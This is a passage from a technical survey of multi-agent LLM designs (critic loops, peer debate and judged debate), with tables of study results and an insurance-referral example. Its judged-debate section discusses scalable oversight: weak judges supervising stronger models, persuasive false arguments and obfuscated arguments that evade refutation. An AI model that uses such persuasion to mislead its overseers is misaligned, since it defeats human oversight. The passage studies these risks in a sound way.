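A Critic that sees only the draft can find contradictions and weak arguments, but it can't find a fact that the draft left out. It would have missed the restaurant's bar, which appeared only on the menu. Some designers withhold the sources anyway. In *Artificial Organisations* (2026), the Critic judges a scholarly draft without the reference material, as a journal reviewer would. A Critic that reviews decisions about a case file should normally have the whole file.

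Tools also help if the system requires the model to check their outputs. *When Tools Lie* (2026) corrupted the tool outputs given to mathematical agents. Claude Haiku got 21 of 29 problems right with no checking, 23 of 29 with either of two optional checks, and 28 of 28 with a mandatory check. The mandatory check wrongly flagged 3.2% of correct outputs, but this didn't lower final accuracy. The optional checks may have done worse mainly because the agents ran them less often.

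Checking can also make results worse. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), repeating a query to verify unreliable results helped Qwen2.5-7B but hurt Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen gained most on questions it could already answer from memory. This makes sense because rejecting a bad source helps only if the model has something better to use instead.

Open criticism lets the Critic raise any fault, but it divides the model's attention among many possible faults. *QED* (2026), on a system for writing mathematical proofs, reports that a single verifier repeatedly missed critical problems when told to check everything. Giving each check its own call avoids this but costs more. A checklist covers only the faults its writer thought of, so a reasonable compromise is a few narrow checks followed by an open-ended one. One of the narrow checks should compare the answer with the original question, because the proof-writing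 models in *QED* sometimes changed the problem slightly and proved the changed version.

The Critic's instructions also need to say explicitly that it can report no fault. A model told to find errors may well report some that don't exist, and each false alarm could overturn a right decision. The original judge in the crash-data system accepted 93% of the 242 right answers but rejected the other 17. Requiring the Critic to quote the passage behind each objection makes false alarms easier to spot.

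Another safeguard is to prune the objections before anyone acts on them. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) did this for machine-written reviews of research papers. Revising the list of concerns removed 4.7 concerns per paper and cut major unjustified criticism by 7.4 points. The share of real issues the reviews covered barely changed.

### Getting a fault corrected

A correct criticism helps only if it changes the decision. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured fault-finding and correction separately on 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems. They used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, in every role and compared several ways of organising the work. In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes a candidate answer, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back. In the shared discussion, three peers can each revise one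 shared candidate answer, and all three must approve it before the system submits it.

| | Pipeline with reviewer | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticisms followed by a changed answer (uptake) | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Reviewer-guided repair rate | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers kept despite a false alarm | 92% | 71% |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often, but the executor usually kept its old answer. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the pipeline still submitted the earlier one. The shared discussion acted on nearly all useful criticism and was more accurate in the end, although it also acted on false alarms more often. On most of the harder problems, both beat a single model with the same number of retries, the pipeline by about 10 to 16 points and the shared discussion by about 14 to 20.

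The two designs differ in several ways, including who sees the candidate and who must approve it, so the comparison can't show that uptake caused the difference in accuracy. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested changes to the pipeline alone. When they required the executor to acknowledge each criticism in words, uptake fell to 17.5% and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could comply without changing its answer. When they put the criticism directly into the executor's working context, accuracy rose to 86.3%, even though uptake was 22.7%, below the original pipeline's. More uptake therefore doesn't always mean more accuracy. These final figures also include retries after an evaluator with the reference answers rejected a submission. A system in actual use wouldn't have those retries.

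The quality of a revision also depends on the model that makes it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) replaced small critics with larger ones while keeping the draft and the revising model fixed. The larger critics wrote critiques that were rated higher, but the revisions didn't improve correspondingly. Larger revising models followed identical critiques more closely and improved the drafts more. A builder who can run only one large model might do better to use it for revision.

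In *MathAdv* (2026), error messages from a proof checker helped models fix local mistakes but didn't reliably help them fix a proof with the wrong strategy. *VerifiAgent* (2025) compared editing an answer with starting again on three kinds of reasoning task. Starting again did better by about one to three points on each kind of task when the model learned why its answer was wrong. When it learned only that the answer was wrong, editing did slightly better.

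Agents that can run code still fail to fix many of the errors they find. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) covers ten agents that carry out tasks on a computer and test their own results. When a test reported an error, it was right 92.65% of the time on average. But the tests caught only 61.43% of wrong results, and the agents fixed about half of the errors they correctly detected.

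### Rounds, the last word and escalation

In Bohnet and colleagues' planning tests, much of the improvement came in the first round, and accuracy kept rising more slowly after that. On coding tasks, *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* found that extra rounds or critics improved results by up to 3.5 points on average.

More rounds can also reduce accuracy. If every round had the same repair rate $r$ and break rate $h$, accuracy would move towards $r/(r+h)$ wherever it started. With a repair rate of 50% and a break rate of 10%, that is about 83%. A Proposer that started at 50% accuracy would improve, but one that started at 92% would fall to 86.8% after one round and 84.7% after two. Real rates change between rounds because the remaining errors are the ones the Critic found hardest to catch, but that mostly reduces the benefit of continuing.

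Most loops stop when the Critic finds no fault, so a wrong acceptance ends the process with the error still in place. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) recommends reducing these wrong acceptances first. It also recommends testing a checker inside the full loop, because one that scores answers well may still give poor guidance. On Blocksworld, Bohnet and colleagues took a majority vote of five critiques in each round, which brought the results close to those with a perfect checker.

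The system also needs a rule for whether the Proposer or the Critic makes the final decision when they disagree. If the Proposer decides, the system resists false alarms but may ignore good criticism, as Yang and colleagues' pipeline did. If the Critic can force a change, the system fixes more errors but also breaks more correct decisions. By the formula, an accurate Proposer should decide unless the Critic's break rate is known to be very low. Where mistakes are expensive, the system can instead send the disagreement to a person, as an insurer can do by referring an application.

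A system can escalate a case only if it leaves the case undecided, and feedback can make it do that less often. In *Beyond QASecClaw* (2026), a model judged whether 32 programs met their specifications. Feedback from a program-checking tool raised its correct verdicts from an average of 12.7 to 22.0, but wrong verdicts also rose from 1 to 7, because the model left far fewer cases undecided. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than an undecided case.

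No person reviews the cases that the Critic wrongly accepts. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) studied systems in which a cheap model answers first and a verifier either accepts the answer or passes the question to a stronger model. By the verifier's judgments, the error rate among accepted answers stayed at about 3%, but the true rate was as high as 32%. Experts therefore need to label a small random sample of the accepted cases at regular intervals. The builder can decide later whether to run the Critic on every case, but without that sample nobody can tell how many errors it misses.

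## Running a debate

In a critic loop, the Proposer's decision stands unless an objection changes it. A peer debate starts with several answers of equal standing, so the builder has to decide how the agents influence one another and how to turn their answers into one decision. In a judged debate, a separate judge decides, and the main difficulty is giving the judge something it can check.

### Peer debate step by step

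Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, describe a procedure that fits most peer debates:

1. Each agent receives the task and answers it without seeing any other answer.
2. Each agent reads the answers so far and answers again.
3. If all the agents now agree, the debate ends with their shared answer. If not, step 2 repeats.
4. If they still disagree after a set number of rounds, the most common answer wins.

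Suppose five agents read the restaurant's file, the expert label is "refer", and the limit is two rounds of revision.

| Agent | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bind | Refer | Refer |
| 2 | Bind | Bind | Refer |
| 3 | Bind | Bind | Bind |
| 4 | Refer | Refer | Refer |
| 5 | Decline | Refer | Refer |

At the start, only Agent 4 has noticed the bar on the menu. Agent 5 wants to decline because it misread the insurer's guidelines. In round 1, Agent 1 rechecks the menu and changes its answer to "refer". Agent 5 sees that nobody else read the guidelines its way and also switches to "refer". In round 2, Agent 2 is now in the minority, so it checks the menu and switches too. Agent 3 never switches, so the debate reaches its limit without full agreement and "refer" wins by four votes to one. A majority vote on the first answers would have taken five calls instead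 of 15, but it would have bound the policy at standard rates.

The same procedure could also have reached the wrong answer, because none of its four steps favours a fact in the file over a mistake most agents share. If Agent 4 had given way to the majority in round 1, no agent would have been left to argue for the right answer.

Hu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a debate like this is more accurate than a majority vote on the first answers. In their model, an agent weighs several possible readings $\theta$ of the task $x$. After seeing the answers $z_1, \dots, z_n$, it believes each reading in proportion to

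$$P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

Here $P(\theta)$ is how plausible the agent found the reading beforehand, and the other factors are the probabilities of the task and of each answer if that reading is correct. The proof requires at least one first answer to come from the right reading, as Agent 4's does. It also treats the answers as independent evidence by multiplying their probabilities. Agents 1, 2 and 3 all overlooked the menu, probably for the same reason, but the formula counts their answers as three separate pieces of evidence for standard rates.

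Their experiments were less clear-cut than the theorem. On three benchmarks with four models, debate beat the majority vote in nine of twelve comparisons, but most of these gains were smaller than the reported margins of error. The largest gain was 4.1 percentage points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on a test of judging which answer follows instructions better. The largest loss was 7.8 points, for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of reasoning tasks, where the vote scored 81.8% and debate scored 74.0%.

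### Who reads what, and when

In the usual design, every agent reads every other agent's answer word for word. Motger and colleagues found that researchers had adopted this design mostly by convention, without systematically comparing it with the alternatives. It takes much more compute as the group grows, because $n$ agents read $n(n-1)$ answers in each round, which is 20 for five agents and 90 for ten.

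If each of five agents reads only two neighbours, the total falls to ten, but information travels more slowly. With the agents arranged in a ring, Agent 4's discovery reaches Agents 3 and 5 in round 1. It reaches Agents 1 and 2 in round 2 only if Agents 5 and 3 pass it on. Alternatively, a central agent can read everything and send the others a summary. This also keeps the reading short, but if the summary leaves out the menu, the other agents may never hear about it.

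*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) tested whether it matters when agents see each other's responses. Three agents running on different models forecast how each of 20 world events would affect inflation, over two rounds. In one version, the agents spoke in turn and could read what others had already said that round. In another, they saw only the previous round. Neither version made the forecasts converge significantly more than when the agents worked alone.

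A version in which a judge model ranked the agents and silenced the lowest-ranked one in round 2 did produce significantly more agreement. Some of that increase may have come simply from removing an outlying forecast, which silencing an agent can do. The experiment also didn't measure the forecasts' accuracy, so it can't show which version forecast best.

Agents can share their answers, their reasons, their confidence or some combination. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested several arrangements on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning. The agents were three copies of Llama 3 8B, each with a different expert persona. By default, one agent wrote a draft and the others replied in turn, usually polishing the draft instead of proposing something new.

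| Arrangement | Mean accuracy on StrategyQA |
|---|---|
| Default discussion | 58.3% |
| Every agent drafts alone, then they discuss | 62.8% |
| Every agent drafts alone, then sees only the others' latest solutions | 65.7% |
| Default discussion with instructions to be critical | 59.4% |
| Agents share reasoning but not final answers | 51.9% |

The arrangement with the least discussion scored highest. Independent first drafts, which the procedure of Hu and colleagues already includes, seem to improve on having one agent draft for everyone with little extra computation, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Kaesberg and colleagues report a gain of 3.3 points from independent drafting, while the means above differ by 4.5 points. They tested the version without discussion only with voting, so its average covers fewer rules for deciding the final answer than the others. A single copy of the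 model answering directly scored 51.7%, hardly better than guessing, so stronger models may respond differently.

When agents share their confidence, the group can give more weight to those that are surer of their answers. Kaesberg and colleagues describe ReConcile, a 2023 system that does this until the agents reach consensus. Weighting by confidence should help only if confident answers are more often right. Qian warns that a discussion can converge on the answer of whichever member sounds most confident.

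### Speaking order

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* that the order in which models read one another's answers can greatly affect accuracy. They ran peer debates on logic and geometry puzzles, changing only the agents' positions. A random order did about as well as a fixed one. Placing the agents with the right answer last raised accuracy on both kinds of puzzle, by 22.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and by 3 to 4 points for the stronger GPT-4o-mini.

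Nobody can use that order, because it requires knowing the right answer beforehand. The result is more useful as a warning that a wrong answer might gain just as much from coming last. When Zhang and colleagues put the right answers first, accuracy fell, yet on the geometry puzzles the small model's agents agreed with one another more than in a fixed or random order. Close agreement at the end of a debate is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

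As a practical substitute, Zhang and colleagues put the agent whose answer has the most support last. On the logic puzzles, this added 8.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B, 3.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.0 for GPT-4o-mini. The method depends on the majority usually being right. In the restaurant example, it would have put one of the three "bind" agents last and probably reinforced their mistake. Unless the majority has been shown to be reliable on similar cases, I would shuffle the order for each case so that no agent always speaks last.

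### Rounds and the final rule

A final rule determines both what the group decides and when it stops talking. Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven. Under their three consensus rules, agents work towards one shared solution until more than half, more than 66% or all of them agree. Under their four voting rules, several solutions can remain open until the agents vote:

- In simple voting, each agent has one vote.
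- In ranked voting, each agent orders the solutions from best to worst.
- In cumulative voting, each agent divides up to 25 points among them.
- In approval voting, each agent votes for as many as it likes.

A simple majority rule would have ended the restaurant debate after round 1, when three of the five agents' answers (60%) were "refer". The 66% rule would have ended it after round 2, when four of the five (80%) were. The answers were still not unanimous at that point.

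The table gives average scores for Llama 3 8B. The single model reasoned step by step before answering.

| Task | Single model | Voting rules | Consensus rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (specialist questions) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
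| StrategyQA (multistep reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

SQuAD scores are F1 and the rest are accuracy, all out of 100. The voting averages exclude approval voting, which failed to produce a final answer in 59% of cases because agents tended to approve everything.

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that voting beats consensus on reasoning tasks by an average of 13.2 points, while consensus beats voting on knowledge tasks by 2.8. The reasoning figure averages gaps of 13.1, 0.2 and 26.4 points, and the largest gap, on murder mysteries, accounts for two thirds of it. On the murder mysteries, the small model often failed to follow the prompt when it worked alone or under consensus rules. The larger Llama 3 70B followed the prompt, and the big gain disappeared. With that model, debate beat a single step-by-step answer in only a few cases.

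Agents had to talk for three rounds before they could vote, but they could reach a consensus immediately. Voting took 3.38 rounds on average and consensus 1.42, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the decision rule from the effect of longer discussion.

SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. Consensus did better than voting on these, and stricter consensus did better still, although voting did better on questions with an answer. A strict consensus rule may be worth testing for professional decisions where wrongly giving an answer is worse than admitting that the file lacks one.

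In a separate test on StrategyQA, three agents talked for one to ten rounds before a simple vote. Accuracy drifted slightly downwards as the rounds increased, except for an abrupt rise at round ten. This is weak evidence that extra rounds do harm, because the decline comes from a straight line fitted to results from one small model, with three runs per setting. Du and colleagues had earlier reported gains from extra rounds. Adding agents while keeping three rounds gave a slight upward trend.

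Kaesberg and colleagues also let agents challenge the group's final answer. This didn't improve the results, and on the reasoning tasks it made about 3% of answers worse. The agents could spot errors, since they challenged 75% of the wrong answers the researchers had planted from another model. They challenged the group's own answer less often when they could read the discussion behind it, especially on StrategyQA.

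A debate can also stop when further rounds change little. Hu and colleagues estimate how accuracy is distributed across a set of cases after each round, and stop when the largest gap between successive cumulative distributions stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. Their calculation uses the number of correct decisions, so it needs labelled cases and is better suited to choosing a round limit during development than to stopping a debate over a new case.

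### Friendly and hostile instructions

Telling agents to argue harder may change only how they express themselves. Qian's September 2026 study of opinion questions gave models either friendly instructions to seek common ground or hostile instructions to test each position and agree only for a substantive reason. The hostile instructions sharply reduced stated agreement, but over 90% of final choices were the same as the initial ones.

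Under friendly instructions, models reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, depending on the size and make-up of the group. Under neutral instructions, they did so in 64.7% to 92.4%, so these models mostly agreed by default.

Pairs of models from different companies reported "leaning disagree" in 43.7% of hostile replies, compared with 12.0% for pairs of copies of one model. Hostility moved most of the copies' replies from "strongly agree" to "leaning agree". Despite disagreeing more openly, the mixed pairs changed their choices about as rarely as the copies did.

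Qian also privately told some models to oppose the message they were answering. These models changed their choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in debates without this instruction. Models usually made an explicit concession when they changed their choice. When a model said it strongly agreed with an objection to its own view, it switched in 55% to 100% of cases, although each percentage is based on only 16 to 20 turns.

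Qian used opinion questions with no correct answers, so we can't tell from the results whether keeping an initial choice helps or hurts accuracy. Models may also change their answers more readily when someone points to a line on a menu than when someone disagrees about university education. In one of Qian's examples, a model did switch after its partner raised a consideration missing from its own reasoning. Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools instead of relying on differences between models.

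The closest evidence on accuracy comes from Kaesberg and colleagues, who tested telling agents to be critical. This raised accuracy by 1.1 points, but the gain was unreliable. I would use neutral instructions and ask agents to cite any fact that the others have missed.

### How a judged debate works

The system assigns each debater a side, and both write an opening argument. In later rounds, each reads the other's arguments and tries to rebut them. The debaters can write at the same time or take turns, though taking turns leaves one side's last argument unanswered. The judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer.

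Verified quotations let a judge check some of the arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. They used a program to compare each quotation with the text and mark exact matches as verified, and they told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

Model judges tend to favour longer arguments, so Khan and colleagues limited each argument to 150 words. The judges also tended to favour a debater based on the order in which the debaters appeared, so each judgment was run twice with the order swapped. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that running both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy and that randomising the order was enough. Asking the judge to reason step by step before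 its verdict either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning and disregarded better arguments from the debaters.

### Judges who know less than the debaters

Most experiments on judged debate compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

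According to Kenton and colleagues, debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in two early experiments, both from 2022, with human debaters and judges. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got better results in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* with hired human debaters, some from New York University's debate team. Only the debaters could read the text behind each question. Judges were significantly more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, and needed less information to decide. More skilled debaters made the judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. Debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't help the judges.

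Khan and colleagues then got good results with models as debaters. The questions were about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens, and each question came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. For each argument, the system generated 16 versions and kept the one that another model call rated most persuasive.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
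|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 89% or more |

The figure for humans who read the full story comes from an earlier study with different readers, and Khan and colleagues treat it as a lower bound. For the model judge, debate closed about 62% of the gap between answering without the story and answering with it, while consultancy closed about 13%. Letting human judges question the debaters did not help.

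The human judges also gave their confidence in each verdict. Keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. If overall accuracy was 88%, the judges were right on about 77% of the rest. An insurer could use a threshold like this to decide which cases to escalate.

When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. A persuasive debater arguing for the right answer can rebut a persuasive opponent, but no one in a consultancy rebuts a misleading consultant.

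Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate also helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets came with an article that the judge couldn't see, five had no article, and one included images that everyone could see. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were four models of equal or lower ability.

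Debate beat consultancy on every set, but this is an easy test because the consultant is wrong half the time. A harder test is to compare debate with the judge answering directly. When the article was hidden, three of the four judges did better with a debate than without one. All four did best when they could read the article.

When there was no hidden article, the advantage mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 did better after a debate than when answering directly (p = 0.037), but this is weak evidence given the number of comparisons. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. On the image questions, the difference was not significant. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference on any kind of task.

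*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites the same three studies as evidence that judges do worse in consultancies whose adviser is wrong half the time. It also points out that people who use a model at work are often already in a consultancy, since they get one model's answer and decide whether to accept it. Their model is probably right more than half the time, so the studies may overstate how much a second debater would help them.

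### Why hidden evidence helps, and how false arguments get through

A judge who can't see the text gets facts as well as arguments from a debate. Suppose an underwriter can't see a restaurant's file, and the debater for standard rates quotes the application form, where the restaurant declares that it serves no liquor. The quotation is genuine, so the program marks it as verified. In a consultancy, the underwriter might never learn that the restaurant's menu lists cocktails, but an opposing debater has a reason to find the list and quote it.

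This example also shows that verified quotations can be incomplete or misleading. Verification proves only that the words appear in the file, so the judge depends on the opponent to find the better passage. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak argument for the right answer, usually because the debater had chosen its quotations poorly. Without verification, they say, a debater could invent a different story in which its own answer was right.

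In a debate over a mathematics problem, the debaters may have no source text to quote. The judge then has to follow the reasoning, and an objection may be as hard to assess as the original argument. If the judge can't tell a sound proof from a plausible one, a fluent false argument has a good chance of winning. For a judge that can solve the problem itself, the debate may only add a well-written case for the wrong answer.

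Assigning sides also leads to more false arguments than letting debaters choose. Kenton and colleagues tested debates in which one debater chose its own answer and an opponent argued for the other. On questions without a hidden article or images, the first debater chose correctly 84% of the time. Compared with a consultant that also chose its own answer, these debates made judges more likely to reject wrong answers but less likely to accept right ones.

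At 84%, right answers outnumber wrong ones by 5.25 to 1, so each percentage point of accuracy the judge loses on right answers cancels 5.25 points gained on wrong ones. This is the repair-and-break problem again, and it fits the overall result. On these questions, the strongest judge was about as accurate with debate as with consultancy, and weaker judges were less accurate with debate. An opponent is most useful when the first debater is often wrong, or when wrongly accepting an answer does much more harm than wrongly rejecting one.

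Even a capable debater may be unable to refute some false arguments. In the prime-counting game of Irving and colleagues, Bob can expose a lie because he knows which half of the range has the wrong count. A long argument might contain an error that no one can find, even though Bob knows the conclusion is false. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues of when debates that split a claim into smaller ones remain reliable despite such arguments. A debate over an insurance file has no comparable guarantee, so its test cases should include some where the wrong side has genuine quotations and a good argument.

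## Choosing what to compare against

A debate often beats a single call to the same model, but this is weak evidence that the arguing helped, because the gain could come from generating more answers or from reviewing them a second time. A fair comparison gives a method without discussion the same number of answers and the same chance to review them.

Voting alone can do a lot. Suppose a model gets 80% of bind-or-decline decisions right, and three copies of it make mistakes independently. A majority vote is right whenever at least two of the copies are:

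$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

That is a gain of almost ten points with no discussion at all. Real copies share many of their mistakes, so they gain less. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, use a standard formula for this. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ agents are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho(n-1)}$$

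independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine agents are worth 1.8, and no number of agents is worth more than two. The effect of a vote therefore depends on how the errors overlap, and the surest way to find out is to run the vote on the test cases.

### Four comparisons and what each rules out

Suppose three copies of a model debate the restaurant's file, answering once and revising once, for six calls in total.

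| Comparison | What happens | Calls | What a debate that beats it must have gained from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | One copy answers once | 1 | Anything, including the extra calls |
| Majority vote | Six copies answer separately and the most common answer wins | 6 | Something other than a larger number of answers |
| No-peer control | Three copies answer, reconsider alone and then vote | 6 | Something other than a second look |
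| Uninformative messages | Three copies answer, read reasoning about a different case, reconsider and then vote | 6 | Something in the messages that bears on this case |

The single call needs a good prompt and enough tokens to reason. The vote, like a debate, needs a sampling temperature above zero. The no-peer control should keep the debate's revision prompt and final vote and omit only the peers' answers. The uninformative messages should be about as long as the real ones.

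The same comparisons work for a critic loop. A fair test of Roy and Singh's three-call system would compare it with a vote among three separate recommendations, and with a Proposer that rechecks its own draft without seeing any objections. A further control would give the Proposer objections written about another applicant's file. If the Proposer still corrected the same mistakes, the specific content of the Critic's objections would explain little of the improvement.

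### Debate against a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debates among five agents with a majority vote on the same agents' first answers. They used seven sets of questions and two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one form of debate, every agent read all the others' answers. In another, each read only some, and in a third, a central agent combined the answers. Each form ran for two, three or five rounds, which makes nine debate setups per model. The table gives average accuracy, and its debate column shows the best of the nine.

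| | One agent | Best debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven tasks | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without arithmetic | 70.5% | 73.4% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all seven tasks | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without arithmetic | 60.2% | 67.4% | 69.7% |

Arithmetic accounts for all of the vote's lead with Qwen. On arithmetic questions, the vote scored 99.0%, one agent 81.4%, and the debate setup with the best overall score 76.0%. That 23-point gap between voting and debate on one task out of seven moves the average by 3.3 points, slightly more than voting's overall lead (76.9% to 73.8%). On the other six tasks, debate and voting were about level. With Llama, voting stayed ahead even without arithmetic.

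Debate had a larger budget than voting. The vote took five calls per question, while a two-round debate took 15 and a five-round debate 30. Extra rounds didn't help much. When every agent read every answer, Qwen's average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. Only three of Qwen's nine debates beat the single agent on the seven-task average, although Choi and colleagues write that debate consistently did so. They offer a theorem to explain why debate adds so little to voting.

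Debate did better on Professional Medicine, the task closest to expert decisions. With Qwen, all nine debates beat the vote, scoring 80.5% to 81.6% against 79.4%. If the test used the standard set of 272 questions, as the percentages suggest, the lead was three to six questions. With Llama, the vote beat every debate, scoring 82.0% against about 80% for the best debate. Given these results, someone building a medical system could reasonably test debate, but shouldn't expect much from it.

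*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared two methods that each used nine model calls per question. In the first, three copies of a model each answered once and revised twice. The second took a vote among nine separate answers. The study tested 23 open models from eleven families, most of the models small, on 100 questions from each of four automatically scored tasks.

| Task | One call | Debate (nine calls) | Vote (nine calls) |
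|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Mean | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate beat the single call by 3 to 7 points on every task except arithmetic, where most models had little room to improve. It had no such advantage over nine votes, and the only significant difference between the two, on common sense, favoured voting. The result is consistent across all 23 models, but they answered the same 100 questions per task, so it is weaker evidence of how the methods would compare on other questions.

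Mixing different models did not make debate more accurate than voting. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three models each and compared each team's debate with nine votes from the same three models. Debate averaged 88.4% and voting 89.4%. A mixed team often includes a model stronger than the single model it replaces, and comparing its debate with a vote among the same members separates the gain due to that change in models from the gain due to discussion. Giving copies of one model different personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, lowered the mean accuracy of debate from 84.4% to 81.9%.

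In an earlier version of the comparison, debate scored 1.8 points below voting because long transcripts had overflowed the context window (the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once), and the software gave no warning. After Ferreira and colleagues fixed this, the two methods scored about the same. Anyone who finds that debate does badly should check that the agents received the whole transcript.

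### A second look without peers

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran both stricter controls. Ten copies of a model answered a question and revised their answers twice. In the debate, each copy read the other nine copies' answers and shortened reasoning. In the no-peer control, it saw only its own previous answer. In the other control, it read reasoning that copies had written about unrelated problems. Each condition used 30 model calls and ended with a vote.

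GSM-Hard consists of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers. MMLU-Hard is a set of 100 difficult questions in physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting.

| Test and model | One call | Debate | No peers | Unrelated reasoning | Tokens, debate | Tokens, no peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
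| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

In the first row, debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy compared with a single call, but copies that never read one another's answers did slightly better. Comparing debate only with a single call can therefore make discussion look more useful than it is. Debate scored below the no-peer control in all six rows. In the four rows for Qwen and Ministral, it was significantly worse than the better of the two controls. The differences for Llama could easily be due to chance.

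In five rows, models did better after reading reasoning about unrelated problems than after debating. This suggests that these models got little from their peers' arguments about the actual question. It doesn't show that irrelevant text is a good method, because the unrelated reasoning was coherent and may have contained useful arithmetic steps.

The single call was a weak baseline because its instructions limited it to four lines of reasoning. Bertalanič and Fortuna also tried one agent with ten times the output limit and instructions to check its work. With this longer call, Qwen scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard using an average of 619 tokens, compared with 60.7% for a debate that used 17,401. The longer call beat debate in four of the six rows, although part of the benefit may have come from its different wording. On GSM-Hard, however, Qwen scored 43.5% with the longer call and 58.8% with debate.

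Test settings can also exaggerate or reverse a difference. With a limit of 350 tokens per answer, Ministral's debate scored 26.3 points below its no-peer control on MMLU-Hard, mostly because 82% of the debaters' final answers were cut off before stating a choice. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap was 3.3 points. Raising Qwen's temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 lowered its no-peer score on MMLU-Hard from 66.7% to 60.0%. Debate scored 61.7% at the higher temperature, but its lead was not significant. The evidence that reconsidering alone is better than debate is therefore weaker on MMLU-Hard than the table suggests.

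### Matching calls or matching tokens

Two methods can make the same number of calls but use very different numbers of tokens. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as the no-peer control, almost entirely because the agents read one another's answers. Ferreira and colleagues found that nine debate calls and nine votes generated about the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens when they included what the models read, and it took 1.6 times as long.

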